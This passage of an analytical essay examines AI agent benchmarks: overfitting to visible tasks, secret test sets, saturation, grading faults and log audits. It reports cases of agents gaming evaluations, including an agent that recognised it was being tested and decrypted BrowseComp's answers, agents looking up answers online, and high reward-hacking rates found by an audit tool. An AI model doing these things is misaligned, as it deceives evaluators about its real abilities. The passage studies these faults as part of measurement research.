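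Two of those runs resemble STeP. On the PinchBench benchmark, two builders wrote playbooks for the visible task categories and had the agent choose one by keyword. The playbooks raised the agents' scores by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases but lowered them by about 15 points each on the hidden ones. STeP might lose less, because its model does not choose policies by keyword. Still, these runs are closer to a test of the Princeton prediction than anything in the original dispute.

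The drop is smaller in Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), *OWE-Bench*, which covers long engineering tasks such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Fourteen models worked on 26 tasks, with 4 to 18 hours for each. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers applied the same scoring formula to the cases they had provided and to hidden ones. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases on average, and the gap depended on how the two sets were related:

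- 10.6 points where the provided and hidden cases were alike
- 20.9 points where the provided cases came with their answers
- 23.8 points where the hidden cases differed by design

The last figure fits the Princeton argument that a test should differ more from the visible cases when the claim is broader, but two tasks account for most of it. Scores fell by 67 to 70 points on those tasks, which require models to work on new machines or in new regions. Without them, the figure is 9.0 points, slightly below the gap for similar cases. On five of the nine tasks with similar cases, the gap was at most 3.1 points. Visible cases can therefore be a good guide to hidden ones, but it's hard to predict when.

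Some of the failures are clearly overfitting. When asked to speed up a Python interpreter, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead. About one in seven software attempts passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading models already did well, so the 18-point gap may not be typical of engineering work. Both studies also concern AI builders. Human developers also have reason to fix the failures they can see, but they may overfit more or less than AI builders do.

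WebArena has no hidden set, so nobody can make this comparison there, but its scores have kept rising. Surfer 2, the agent with short category-specific prompts, reached 69.6 percent in 2025, almost twice STeP's score. Such a large gain with much lighter instructions would be unlikely if detailed site policies had been the main source of progress. Better models probably account for most of the rise. But Surfer 2's developers worked with the same public tasks, so 69.6 percent may still overestimate its performance on new websites.

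### Secrecy and saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that designers should not rely on keeping tests secret alone. They studied 60 text-based benchmarks, including some for agents, to find out which were saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together to be ranked reliably. Nearly half were highly saturated, and the four private benchmarks were about as saturated as the 56 public ones.

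This looks like evidence against the Princeton paper's advice to keep test sets secret. It is weak evidence, because saturation and overfitting are different things. For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues took the highest score, s₁, and the fifth-highest, s₅, and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,  saturation index = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. An index near 1 means that the top five are indistinguishable, and an index near 0 means that they are well separated. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated SE from the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself.

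*Illustration 4: saturation and inflated scores.* Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, the best model scores 80 percent and the fifth-best scores 75. The square root of 400 is 20, so

SE = √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 20) ≈ 0.13.

R is then about 0.38 and the index about 0.87, which counts as high saturation. If overfitting had added 10 points to every score, the same models would get 70 and 65 percent on new tasks. The index for those scores would be 0.89, so removing all the inflation would barely change it.

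Overfitting can even make a benchmark look less saturated on the index, because the top scores spread out when one developer overfits far more than the others. STeP's ten-point lead would have had this effect on WebArena in 2024. A clean benchmark will still saturate once the leading models can all do its tasks.

Akhtar and colleagues set out to test whether public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, but the index also does not measure speed, because it describes the leaderboard at a single moment. Four private benchmarks are also too few to show much. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 7 percent of the time, and chance could plausibly have explained even a result in which no private benchmark was saturated.

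Their practical advice is compatible with the Princeton paper's. They recommend larger test sets and regular updates, including rotating hidden subsets, because developers can tune their systems to any fixed test over time, even without seeing the questions.

Test answers also have to stay secret from the agents themselves, and encryption doesn't stop an agent that can search for the key. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts on the web, and its answers are encrypted. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026) ("Why is the progress of large models getting harder to measure?"), reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a benchmark, then found and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions.

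The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has a different reason for doubting that secrecy is essential. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he points out that statisticians advised locking test sets away, while machine learning researchers put them online and reused them for years. Models that ranked higher on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, still tended to rank higher on other image datasets, although their accuracy figures did not carry over. Hardt concludes that the useful product of a benchmark is its ranking.

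Hardt also worked on *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019), which covered more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. The study compared the public rankings, which competitors could check repeatedly, with final rankings from a test set used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

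Kaggle's competitors could not see the answers to their test set, but WebArena's tasks and checks are public. The Kaggle result is therefore reassuring about repeated scoring and much less so about public tasks.

Hardt thinks that contamination has made rankings of language models less trustworthy too, because a worse model may beat a better one if it has trained more on similar questions. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. This would only partly solve the problem for agents, because their scaffolds would still contain different amounts of knowledge about the test.

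The results from OWE-Bench mostly agree with Hardt. The provided and hidden cases rank the fourteen models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.96. The exception is Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points higher on the provided cases and would have risen from eighth place to fifth if only those had counted. Visible tests can rank competitors well if all of them overfit to a similar degree, but the complaint about STeP was that it had more site-specific preparation than its rivals. A company deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know its score, not just its rank. In OWE-Bench, the three strongest models scored 64 on the provided cases and 48 on the hidden ones, a difference that could easily change the decision.

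### Faults that hidden tests leave in place

A hidden test normally uses the same scoring rule as the public one, so it inherits any faults in that rule. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives an example from τ-bench's airline tasks. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and an agent passes these if it leaves the booking unchanged. An agent that returned an empty response every time scored 38 percent, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. That agent would presumably do about as well on hidden tasks of the same kind.

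According to the checklist paper, faulty string matching in WebArena overestimates agents' performance by 5.2 percent. *WebArena Verified* also found errors that underestimate it. Some benchmarks have much larger errors. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics processors, overstated the rate of correct answers by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few inputs.

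Grading faults can also create a false difference between two agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which the Princeton critics run with many collaborators, compared two scaffolds on τ-bench, a general-purpose one and one called Tool-Calling. Across nine models, Tool-Calling led by 13 points. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces the lead to a fault in the grading. The grader ran when the general-purpose agent handed the customer over to a human, but it skipped many of that agent's other runs. Grading those runs afterwards turned the lead into a tie and reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among the archived runs.

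The two agents tie after the correction, so the original 13-point gap is not evidence that generality lowers scores or that the other scaffold had been fitted to the test. The tie does not prove that the general agent served customers well, though. Most of its extra passes came from tasks that only require looking something up, which τ-bench marks as correct whenever the database is unchanged, even if the agent's response is empty.

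The correction applies only to τ-bench. On two other benchmarks, one for reproducing scientific papers and one for fixing software, Kapoor and colleagues found that task-specific scaffolds beat the general one in 20 of 24 comparisons. That advantage may come from better tools or from knowledge of the test, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

For this reason the critics have increasingly turned to logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent received and did. For the leaderboard's first large study, they collected 21,730 runs, using nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts the collection at 29,923 runs and 54 models a year later. In the logs, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent found the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found that a scaffold in τ-bench's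 official code had real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. They discovered this small version of the lookup table only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the scaffold's results.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who include three of the 2024 critique's five authors, accept that benchmark designers can close off known shortcuts but argue that no designer can foresee them all, especially as agents become more capable. Logs can also show that a score is too low. The researchers found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had hidden nearly half of what leading agents could do, measured by how often an agent succeeds in five out of five attempts.

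They describe log analysis as necessary but not sufficient. In STeP's case, a full log would show the model following its policies, but someone would have to run it on a site with different addresses to find out how it performs there.

Reading logs at this scale requires automation. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackDetect, an audit tool that uses a language model to examine the records of finished runs. It flags a score as misleading only if there is evidence that the benchmark made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. Opening a file the agent should not have seen does not count if the agent makes no use of it.

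They applied the tool to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. On one science benchmark, 67 percent of runs showed evidence of both an available shortcut and reward hacking, which means earning a score in an unintended way. On another benchmark, the figure was 66.7 percent of tasks. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures don't estimate how inflated agent scores are in general, because the two percentages are the headline results from 15 benchmarks and the comparisons cover only cases with a shortcut to measure. A strict reading also counts some behaviour that most people would not call cheating, such as reproducing a well-known published solution.

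OWE-Bench shows why log analysis can't replace hidden tests. Cole and colleagues reviewed all 2,912 runs, using language models to read each one and people to check the findings. They found attempts to gain points without doing the intended work in 38 runs (1.3 percent), and eight of those attempts succeeded. Yet scores fell by 18 points on the hidden cases. Most of that drop came from agents that did the intended work on the examples they were given but failed to allow for others, so a reviewer looking for misconduct would have found nothing wrong with their runs.

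SWE-bench Verified had both kinds of problem. It tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software, and it was for a time the standard measure of AI coding ability. OpenAI had helped select and check its tasks. 虎嗅网 reports that on 23 February 2026 the company announced it would stop publishing scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models repeatedly failed and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some of the grading tests checked for features that the task never mentioned, and others accepted only the wording of the original fix. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI chose tasks that looked suspicious. OpenAI also found signs of memorisation in models from several companies. In one task, a correct fix needed a parameter whose name appeared nowhere in the problem, and GPT-5.2 supplied it after recalling that a later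 version of the software had something similar.

Agents could not see the grading tests in SWE-bench Verified during a run, but this did not protect the benchmark because the software projects and their original fixes were public. A held-out set for this kind of work would need bugs whose fixes nobody has published, and OpenAI has since moved towards evaluations with new, unpublished tasks.
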